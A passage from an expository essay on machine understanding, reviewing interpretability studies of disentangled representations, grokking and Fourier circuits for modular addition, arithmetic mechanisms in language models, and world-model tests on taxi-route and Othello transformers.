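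Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on such tasks, using observations scrambled by a fixed random network. They then froze the trained networks and fitted a linear formula to predict the coordinates from the hidden values, using points from three quarters of the plane. In the remaining quarter, the formula had a median r² of 0.96 across five networks, compared with 0.97 when they fitted it on all four quarters. The hidden layer evidently represented the coordinates linearly despite the scrambling. But the networks had trained on the whole plane, so only the formula was tested on a region left out of its fitting.

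The theorem also does not solve the rotation problem. If w and h lie along perpendicular directions in a hidden layer, u and v lie along two other perpendicular directions, and a linear formula can read u and v just as easily as w and h. A set of tasks that each depend on only a few factors could favour w and h. Vafidis and colleagues cite a proof of this kind by Lachapelle and colleagues, who also had to force each task to use few parts of the representation.

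### Unseen combinations

The main practical reason to separate factors is that it should help a network generate new combinations of them. A network that has learned armchairs and round office-chair bases in separate latents should be able to combine the two. Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE generated an armchair on such a base, although the training data contained none. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) states that a proper test must use combinations absent from the training data, although each value of each factor must occur there.

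Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, ran such tests at several levels of difficulty. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) reports that in these tests highly disentangled VAEs succeeded when the training data lacked only one full combination of all the factors, which left many similar pictures to learn from, but failed when the data lacked every picture with certain combinations of a few factors, such as all hearts on the right-hand side. Schott and colleagues tested 17 approaches and also found evidence that disentanglement does not solve the problem.

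Montero and colleagues got the same outcome when they gave the decoder perfectly separated factors, so imperfect disentanglement alone does not explain it. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network to find the cause. Their network receives an x and a y coordinate through separate inputs and is trained to draw a blurred dot at that position. The training dots lie in a square ring, so they cover every value of x and every value of y, but none is in the middle.

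The network draws several dots in the wrong places when asked for one in the middle. It has in effect memorised the training pictures, and it overlays those that match the requested x with those that match the requested y, whereas a correct picture must match both at once. Liang and colleagues found that the two coordinates became more entangled from layer to layer, so the network lost the separation present in its input. When they changed the design or the training data so that the network had to turn each coordinate into a pattern of pixels, it handled new combinations well after training on little data.

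A disentanglement score usually measures only the latent layer, not what the decoder does with the latents. Disentanglement in that one layer therefore isn't evidence that the whole network treats the factors separately.

Other studies report mixed results on whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations of factors. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that two earlier studies of VAEs found no relation, or an inverse one, and suggests storing each factor as several numbers instead of one. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites work in which disentanglement did help in particular settings. Models that separate factors can also fail on new values of a single factor. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes a VAE with perfectly separated factors that, when shown an object in a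 new colour, redrew it in a colour from its training data.

### Factors that interact

Some factors are hard to separate because the meaning of one depends on another. In Higgins and colleagues' data set, a heart looks different at each of the 40 angles, but an oval looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter. A picture of a square could therefore have come from any of four angles. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), even highly disentangled models fail on new combinations when factors interact.

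*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) examined networks that divide a picture into objects. The networks handled new rotations that changed a shape's overall arrangement but left its local features the same. This suggests that they relied on familiar parts in new arrangements, a different kind of structure from a list of independent factors.

Such a list is not enough to describe a picture with two objects. A picture of a yellow triangle beside a red square contains the same colours and shapes as one of a red triangle beside a yellow square. To tell them apart, a representation must record which colour belongs to which shape. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* records this with *role–filler bindings*, in which each object has roles such as "colour" and "shape", and each role has a filler such as "yellow" or "triangle". The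 network can look up the yellow object and read off its shape.

Maps depend even more on relations. Suppose a network has one latent for each of the 180 streets on the driver's grid, showing whether that street is open. If closures are independent, the code gets a perfect mutual information gap. But the latents don't show which corners each street connects, so nobody could plan a trip from them alone. A measure of how well a code separates the things that vary can't detect this omission, because the connections stay the same whichever streets are closed. For the same reason, it can't detect whether a code includes Newton's law, which stays fixed while masses and distances change, or the instruction to repeat in the program for the string of 0001s.

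Disentanglement measures a representation's parts but not the relations between them. It is therefore a reasonable measure of structure for chairs, whose angle, size and legs vary more or less independently, but a poor one for Tamir and Shech's introductory examples, a map and a proof. To test the relations in a map, an investigator could change one of them, for instance by closing a street, and check whether the system reroutes the trips that used that street and no others.

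## Addition: a small network that finds the rule and language models that mix methods

A list of separate factors can't express a rule of arithmetic, just as it can't express which corners a street connects. Modular addition is a good task for looking for such a rule in a network, because there are few enough problems to check every answer and a network that solves them can be small enough to analyze in detail.

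Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. A clock works the same way with 12, which is why five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits, or about half that if a + b and b + a share an entry. The rule can be written in Python as `(a+b)%113`, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits.

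A network can solve its training problems with either a table or a rule, but only a rule helps with problems it has never seen. Shifts that raise a by one and lower b by one are a natural choice for Π, the family of changes in Freeborn's stability test, because they leave the answer the same. These shifts connect the 113 problems that share each answer. If a network has memorised 30% of the problems, about 34 in each group of 113, most shifts lead to a problem it can't answer.

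### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic tasks of this kind often start to generalise very late. The networks answered every training problem correctly but did poorly on the test problems until, after much more training, their test results improved sharply. They called this *grokking*, after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one of the researchers discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

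*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition problems modulo 113, or about 3,830. From the dimensions they give, it had roughly 227,000 parameters, or 59 for each training problem. Unlike Freeborn's doughnut network, it had more than enough parameters to memorise the training problems, and at first it did. It soon answered all the training problems correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

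The training included *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which pushes every weight towards zero unless it helps reduce errors. Without weight decay or similar pressure, the networks never grokked. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training problems, the delay disappeared and the networks improved on training and test problems together.

### Addition by angles

At frequency k, the trained network represents each number a by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and stores that angle as a cosine and a sine. It then calculates an answer in three steps.

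1. It combines the two numbers' cosines and sines to get those of the summed angle, for example cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
2. It gives every candidate answer c from 0 to 112 a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
3. It does this for several frequencies at once, adds up the scores and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

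At frequency 1, each unit is worth 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees. The number 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees, and these angles add up to 401.4 degrees. That is the same position on the circle as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. A full turn of 360 degrees corresponds to 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. More important evidence came from *ablation*, which means deleting part of a network's computation to see what changes. When they removed everything except the key frequencies from the scores, the network's loss (a measure of error that also reflects confidence) fell by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines,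 the loss rose from almost nothing to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for random guessing. The network therefore uses these angles to compute its answers, and the rest of what it stores slightly raises the loss. The ablations are stronger evidence than the linear probe gave for the orbit transformer.

### When the rule appears

Nanda and colleagues then tested versions of the network saved during training, both with only the five key frequencies and with those frequencies removed. They found that training had three stages.

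For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised, and the key frequencies did almost nothing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its performance hardly changed, but removing the key frequencies damaged its answers to the training problems more and more, so it was coming to depend on the rule. Test accuracy jumped only in the third stage, up to about pass 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution that obscured the rule.

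A tester who looked only at the answers around pass 9,000 would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general. The tests that isolate frequencies reveal the rule earlier than the answers do, but only in hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies from the finished network.

These results support the minimality requirement better than anything in the earlier cases, because the network became more reliable on new problems as it discarded stored information it didn't need. Beckmann and Queloz also cite a 2024 finding by DeMoss and colleagues that a network's complexity, measured by description length or a substitute for it, typically falls when the network groks. The sum of squared weights also fell in the network trained on addition modulo 113, most sharply in the third stage. But this sum is a poor substitute for description length, because halving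 every weight would divide it by four without making the network any shorter to describe.

Freeborn repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer trained on 60% of the problems. Test accuracy again rose long after training accuracy. Most of the variation in the network's scores was concentrated in a few frequencies, as one would expect if the scores depended only on a + b. A memorised table would spread the variation over many frequencies. Freeborn didn't remove any frequencies, so the replication provides less evidence about how the network calculates, but the network's success on the other 40% of problems is good evidence that it had a rule.

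That rule covers a narrow family of tasks. Changing one number makes the Python program add modulo 109. In the network, 113 determines the angle of every number and every candidate answer, so the network would have to relearn nearly all of those angles. Freeborn likewise finds no sign of a general grasp of arithmetic beyond the fixed modulus.

### Why five frequencies

If the arithmetic were exact, one frequency would be enough. Any one of the angles identifies a number completely, so the other four are redundant in the strict sense: one could calculate them from the first. But the right answer would win by very little. It scores 1, its nearest rivals score cos(2π/113), and the difference is

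1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

Choosing a different frequency doesn't help. Beckmann and Queloz explain that higher frequencies make the answer more precise because their peaks are sharper, but also add false peaks. That is true of the curve, but the candidates are whole numbers and 113 is prime, so at every frequency from 1 to 112 the 113 candidates sit at the same 113 evenly spaced points on the circle, in a different order. Two wrong answers are therefore always right next to the correct one. If the answer is 13, the closest wrong answers are 12 and 14 at frequency 1, and 69 and 70 at frequency 2.

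Several frequencies together work much better because a close rival on one circle is usually far away on another. For instance, a candidate that is 8 too high is one step from the right answer at frequency 14 but almost opposite it at frequency 35. If all frequencies have equal weight, the right answer's lead over the best wrong one grows as follows:

| Frequencies used | Lead of the right answer | Error in each cosine that the lead can absorb |
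|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0015 | 0.0008 |
| 14, 35 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.41 | 0.24 |
| All from 1 to 56 | 56.5 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which every error lowers the right answer's score and raises its rival's. With five frequencies, each cosine can have about 300 times as much error as with one. The fourth frequency adds little by itself and even slightly reduces the error each cosine can have, so the benefit depends on which frequencies the network has.

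The smallest circuit is therefore not the most stable one. A circuit with one frequency fails completely if that frequency is removed. If any one frequency is removed from the circuit with five, the other four still put the right answer ahead by at least 0.76. When Nanda and colleagues deleted single key frequencies from the real network, its loss rose significantly. This is compatible with the calculation, because loss can rise when a network becomes less confident, even if its answers are still right.

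This redundancy adds almost nothing to the description length. Specifying a frequency between 1 and 56 takes fewer than 6 bits, so specifying five takes 29 bits, compared with 87,000 for the table. Similarly, the regular city's short description kept every detour. The two meanings of "minimal" matter here. The network improved when it dropped the memorised answers, which it didn't need and which interfered with the rule. Dropping four of its five frequencies would have made it fragile by removing redundancy.

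Weight decay probably favours several frequencies too. With only one frequency, a network would need scores about 1,600 times larger to get the same lead, which would take much larger weights. So although weight decay removed the table, it does not quite favour the smallest circuit.

### Other circuits for the same task

Networks designed or trained differently can learn different circuits. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use between three and eight frequencies, while simple networks without attention (the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text) use a number of frequencies up to half the modulus. For a modulus of 113, that would be 56, as in the last row of the table. With all 56, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the right one scores 56.

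In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a second circuit, which they called the Pizza. It finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle, whereas the Clock adds their angles. The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the two angles, α and β, and later processing converts this to the full sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, so when the two points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. Two numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at the others, so redundancy across frequencies helps this circuit as well.

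*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* later argued that the two circuits are versions of one mechanism and that networks often contain elements of both. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2026) compared hundreds of trained circuits in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* and also found them similar.

Multiplication modulo a prime shows how an investigator can miss a compact rule by looking for it in the wrong terms. Networks can learn this task too, but earlier analyses found that they used all the frequencies at once, which looked like a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of frequencies. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, and their product is 3¹², which is 2. When the analysis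 orders the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's representation is again concentrated in a few frequencies, and the network is found to reduce multiplication to addition.

### Language models: heuristics or a helix?

Language models learn arithmetic along with many other things, from text that nobody selected to teach it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether these models memorise sums or find a method. They studied four models, including two sizes of Llama 3, on problems with two numbers. They first swapped parts of the models' computation between problems to find which ones mattered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the answer formed in the second half of the network, where about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce it.

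Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern, and an automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one. One neuron becomes active on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain last digit. For 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron for the range 150 to 180 and one for the last digit 8 together narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178. A neuron for a narrower range could then single out 158.

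Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test whether the model relies on it, they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other problems. Most answers were still correct because several other patterns also supported them. The model had more relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from having too few heuristics. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' combined push towards the answer was weaker.

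The researchers checked saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no grokking-like shift from memorised sums to a rule. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B as well as Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which were also among the four models, and reached a more favorable conclusion. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right and Llama 98.0%. They found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, and they call this shape a helix.

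To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model one sum and replaced its hidden values for the first number with those from another sum. This raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34 points. Inserting only the helix, which has nine components, still raised it by 7.21. The nine components that best summarise the hidden values by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. They conclude that the models add by rotating the helix, much as the small network adds angles. But they couldn't find the step where the model combines the two rotations, and the evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama, the most accurate of the three models.

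The helix is also redundant, because for numbers below 100, a number's position on the circle of 100 already determines its positions on the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a simpler alternative by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers. The fit was excellent (R² = 0.997), but when they added numbers using their positions on the line, less than 20% of the sums up to 100 were correct, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They describe the circles as "a built-in redundancy to avoid errors from their imperfect representations".

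The four circles don't protect against all errors equally. If they have equal weight, the right answer leads the numbers next to it by 2.9, but leads the numbers ten above and ten below by only 0.19, because those match it on three of the four circles. This agrees with GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, it was off by exactly ten 74% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, and found that sums that need carrying were no more common among the answers ten too low.

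### Are these different methods?

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle of ten responds to every tenth sum, so it would count as a heuristic for the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, a 2024 study, similarly finds that some layers estimate the size of the answer while others work out remainders, such as whether the answer is even or odd. Combining an estimate with remainders is a good algorithm if each part is accurate. People who add column by column also work out the last digit separately from the rest.

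Description length doesn't settle the question either. GPT-J needs about 4,587 neurons to get 80% of the sums right. Kantamneni and Tegmark summarised what each neuron reads from the helix in a formula with 27 adjustable numbers, or about 124,000 numbers in all. A table of all the sums has 10,000 entries, so for this task alone it would be smaller than even a simplified description of the circuit. The helix looks more economical if the task family also includes subtraction, where it works nearly as well, or other uses of numbers. The case for crediting GPT-J with some understanding of addition rests on the helix and its reuse, and hardly at all on compactness.

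A better test would use much longer numbers, because a digit-by-digit method works at any length, while a collection of ranges and remainders may not. Both studies used only numbers that the models process as a single token, up to 1,000 at most, so their results don't show whether the models' methods extend to longer numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced similar parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Beckmann and Queloz report that the model adds 36 and 59 by combining three results: a rough estimate near 92, the last two digits (95), and the last digit (5). The estimate rules out 195, which has the same last two digits. The third result is redundant because the second already includes the last digit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same types of features in individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

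Llama 3.1 8B represents the twelve months in a circle, as it should if it understands that January follows December. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model nevertheless uses ordinary addition to find the month six months after August. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, instead of moving halfway round the circle. The addition relies on features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 units, not every 12. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a summary by the company behind the study, locates this addition in the model's 18th layer and reports that the same mechanism handles "What is 7 + 9?" and "What is two days after Friday?"

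The finding shows why the criterion must require a system to use its structured representation. An investigator who found the circle of months and stopped there would have credited the model with the wrong method. The method it does use is arguably better evidence of understanding, because one addition mechanism for numbers, days and months takes less storage than a separate clock for each. For each new cycle, the model needs only a way to convert the total.

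*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It finds that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in what they can do with them. In models trained from scratch on addition, whether circles appeared depended on how the model split numbers into tokens. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representation a model learned varied at random with the training algorithm.

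### Principles among shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz use these results to argue that language models understand some things, but differently from humans. They distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has *conceptual* understanding when one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. It has *state-of-the-world* understanding when it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes, as the Othello transformer does with the board. It has *principled* understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that generates them. Their main example of principled understanding is the network that adds modulo 113. They cite Wilkenfeld's account in support, because the network has compressed its stored cases into a rule.

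In a language model, however, a circuit of this kind rarely works alone. Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model develops for the same task, so it has what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of memorised text, shallow shortcuts and general principles operating in parallel. Othello networks also contain neurons that track how late in the game it is and favour squares that are often played at that stage. In tests of logical reasoning, researchers found a circuit that handles the form of an argument correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can overwhelm that circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

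Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models that mix methods don't warrant the trust we give to a person who explains many facts by a few principles, because correct answers alone don't show which mechanism produced them. They acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but say people can override them and look for something simpler.

This is a persuasive objection to shortcuts that give wrong answers outside familiar cases, but a less persuasive one to parallel mechanisms in general. Beckmann and Queloz treat the five frequencies as a small-scale example of the mix, but each frequency applies the same correct rule to every problem, and having five makes the rule more reliable. In Claude's addition, the rough estimate and the last two digits supply different parts of the answer, so both are needed. Only the shortcuts that fail on some problems are a reason for distrust, but a requirement to store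 everything in minimal form would also count against the five frequencies and Claude's method of addition.

For language models, it therefore makes more sense to apply the criterion to the mechanism behind a particular kind of answer than to the whole model. A model's total size is weak evidence of whether it adds by a rule, because most of its storage is unrelated to addition. An investigator who finds a compact, well-organised circuit also has to measure how much it contributes to the answer when other mechanisms disagree. The small network had the rule for addition while memorised answers still outweighed it in the output, and weight decay later removed those answers. A language model has room to keep its shortcuts, so they could outweigh a rule it has learned indefinitely.

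## A model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that had much less to learn than a language model because they were trained only on routes through Manhattan. Like the imagined driver with the lists, these models received only directions, and the researchers examined whether the models had learned anything like the other driver's map.

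The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example names a start and a destination, lists the turns as compass directions such as north or south-east, and closes with a marker for the end of the ride. The researchers trained separate models on three sets of routes:

- *Shortest paths* connect the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 (2.9 million routes).
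- *Noisy shortest paths* connect the same points after random delays, which stand in for traffic, have changed which route is shortest (31 million).
- *Random walks* start anywhere and take a random street at every corner. The destination is wherever the walk stops (91 million).

All three models did very well on trips between pairs of places that did not occur together in training. The turn they ranked highest was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were legal and reached the destination. The model trained on shortest paths produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

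The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that left the destination reachable in under 100 moves. The table gives the share of rides that still succeeded.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
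| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A shortest path has about 38 turns on average, so at a detour rate of 1%, only about a third of rides contain a detour. Roughly that share of the shortest-path model's rides failed, which suggests a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk model was far more robust. But at a detour rate of 75%, its success rate fell to 51% when the researchers replaced its choices with the legal turns it had ranked lowest.

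The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of places and drew the intersections at their real locations. Whenever a turn was legal, they drew the real street. Otherwise they added a false street, chosen to make as much of the remaining route as possible work. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

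### Histories that share a state

Vafa and colleagues based two further tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about worlds with finitely many states. A history is the series of moves so far. Call two histories s and t equivalent, written s ~ t, when exactly the same continuations are possible after both:

s ~ t if, for every continuation x, sx is legal exactly when tx is legal.

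The theorem implies that the smallest machine that can keep track of which moves are legal has one state for each class of equivalent histories, and that this machine is unique apart from the names of its states. It needs at least one state per class because a machine that put two histories with different legal continuations into the same state would treat them alike and get at least one continuation wrong. One state per class is enough because adding the same legal move to two equivalent histories gives two equivalent histories, so the current class and the next move determine the next class.

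The class contains only the information about the past that affects what can come next, and all of it. It is a minimal sufficient representation for predicting the future, rather than the picture's label. For the taxis, each state is a pair of current intersection and destination, except for one extra state for a finished ride. There are about 21 million such pairs. The turns the taxi took to reach the intersection are a nuisance variable.

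In the *compression test*, two histories lead to the same state, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. In the *distinction test*, the histories lead to different states, so if a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should accept it only after that one.

A transformer gives every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if each of its steps had a probability above 1%. For the compression test, they sampled 30 continuations after one history in a pair, and the pair failed if the model rejected any of them after the other. For the distinction test, they measured recall (the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model also distinguishes) and precision (the share of the model's distinctions that are correct).

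### Both tests on four intersections

Suppose a town has four intersections at the corners of a square, with two-way streets along the sides. There are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of position and destination. The smallest state machine that tracks a ride needs one state for each combination and one for the finished ride, or 17 in total.

On a ride from 1 to 4, the histories "east, south" and "south, east" both bring the taxi to 4, where it may stop or drive on to the north or west. A model that accepts "stop" after only one of these histories fails the compression test, because its answer depends on which route the taxi took, which no longer matters.

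In an example of the distinction test, two taxis have both driven east from 1 to 2, but one is heading for 3 and the other for 4. Each may now go west or south, so their legal next turns are identical. Among continuations of up to two steps, only "south, stop" distinguishes them, because it is legal for the taxi heading for 4 but not for the other. A model that no longer represented the destination could still predict every legal next turn correctly in this case, but it would fail the test.

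The compression test checks minimality, because irrelevant details of the route should not change the model's output, and the distinction test checks sufficiency. As with the inductive-bias probe, both tests are needed, because a model that ignored the history would pass the compression test. Both require only the model's probabilities and the true map, so researchers can apply them without looking inside the network.

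For the same reason, the two tests can't measure how much the network stores. A model that kept every turn and recalculated the taxi's position at each step would pass both, and a transformer has access to all the earlier turns. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the tests to the network's internals by comparing which neurons are active after two histories. It concludes that transformers that write out intermediate steps recover the states of the small finite-state automata they were trained to follow.

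### Near-perfect turns, mediocre scores

The taxi models scored as follows, where a perfect map would score 1 throughout:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

If a model's next turns were exactly right after every history, it would pass both tests, because a continuation is legal when each of its steps is legal. But a model can be nearly perfect at choosing next moves without any record of the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full, but its recall on the distinction test is zero.

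Testing next turns has a similar weakness in Manhattan. The intersections share only 104 different sets of legal turns, so a model can choose a legal turn without identifying the intersection. The random-walk model passed the compression test 100% of the time when continuations were one turn long.

But with full continuations, the test is very strict. If a continuation has 60 turns, a pair must pass 30 × 60 = 1,800 checks, and a model that failed one check in 2,600 at random would score 0.50. The score also depends on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression score rose to 0.79, while its recall was still 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a different test, partly to avoid such sensitive thresholds. A score of 0.50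 is therefore good evidence that the model makes errors that next-turn accuracy doesn't reveal, but it doesn't show how wrong the model's map is.

### Othello

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes transformers trained on records of games, with no information about the rules or the board. Beckmann and Queloz compare such a model to a crow outside a window that hears the moves but can't see the board, and eventually starts calling out moves itself.

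According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes can read the board from OthelloGPT's hidden values. Editing these values along the probes' directions changed the model's moves, so it appears to use this information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all seven learned the board's layout, with similar features.

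Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of the original models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two had scored similarly on next moves and probes. The championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic model. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that the synthetic model did better because games between random players contain the bad moves that champions avoid, so in theory they show every possible move.

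There is also evidence that Othello models compute the board state piecemeal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, attributed the board representation to many local rules, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* cites it as showing that the model's representation of the game is fragmented. This fits Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis*. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often understand something about their subject, but that their competence tends to consist of locally reliable fragments rather than a few reusable principles.

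A collection of local rules can still cover every case, though. The synthetic model's scores are close to perfect, and detours hardly affect it. If it really relies on many local rules, its representation of the board is structured and stable, but the procedure that produces it is not compact. The compression test can't detect how many rules the model uses, because it checks only whether the model treats move sequences that lead to the same board alike.

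### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a map after all. For each intersection, they averaged the hidden values over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction in the hidden layer for that intersection. They could then tell where a taxi was by checking which direction was most active. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

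To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers started with a taxi one move from its destination. They edited the model's hidden values to place the taxi at a different intersection, also one move from the destination but requiring a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without the edit, and edits using random intersections worked 8% of the time.

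The model also represents how the streets connect. Beckmann and colleagues trained linear probes to predict which intersection a given turn leads to. The probes were right 89% of the time at intersections left out of their training. A disentanglement score can't detect this kind of relation.

A taxi needs the direction of its destination as well as a map. The researchers found a plane in the hidden layer where the angle indicates this direction, and they call the plane the goal compass. When they removed the plane, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of trips of 18 to 32 moves that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

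The model's routes produced such a strange map because the directions representing different intersections overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. The directions for 4,516 intersections share a layer of 1,600 numbers, and most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. The signal for the correct intersection is usually strong enough to dominate, but it weakens late in a ride if the destination is still far away. A wrong intersection can then become more active than the right one, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there. Positions late in a ride but far from the destination make up only 0.1% of training positions. In rides between random pairs of places, like those used to reconstruct the map, they make up 5% of positions and account for 57% of the rides that go wrong. The overlap does less harm than it might because the most similar directions tend to belong to intersections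 with the same legal turns.

These findings also change how to interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories, and in every pair the hidden values encoded the correct shared intersection after both histories, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the histories fixed but moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model had encoded the same location for both routes, but longer continuations gave it more chances to make an error later.

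Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". The editing experiments are strong evidence against that conclusion for the random-walk model. But the failures on detours are real. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, success under the harsher detours rose only from 63% to 72%. The criterion also requires stability, and an accurate map is of limited use to a model that keeps losing track of its position.

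### Routes, size and training objectives

The models trained on shortest paths, by contrast, seem to lack the map itself. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17% in the noisy one. A trained probe read the position in the shortest-path model with 92% accuracy, but editing along the probe's directions redirected the taxi in only about 20% of trials. Most of what the probe read was evidently not in a form the model used to choose its turns.

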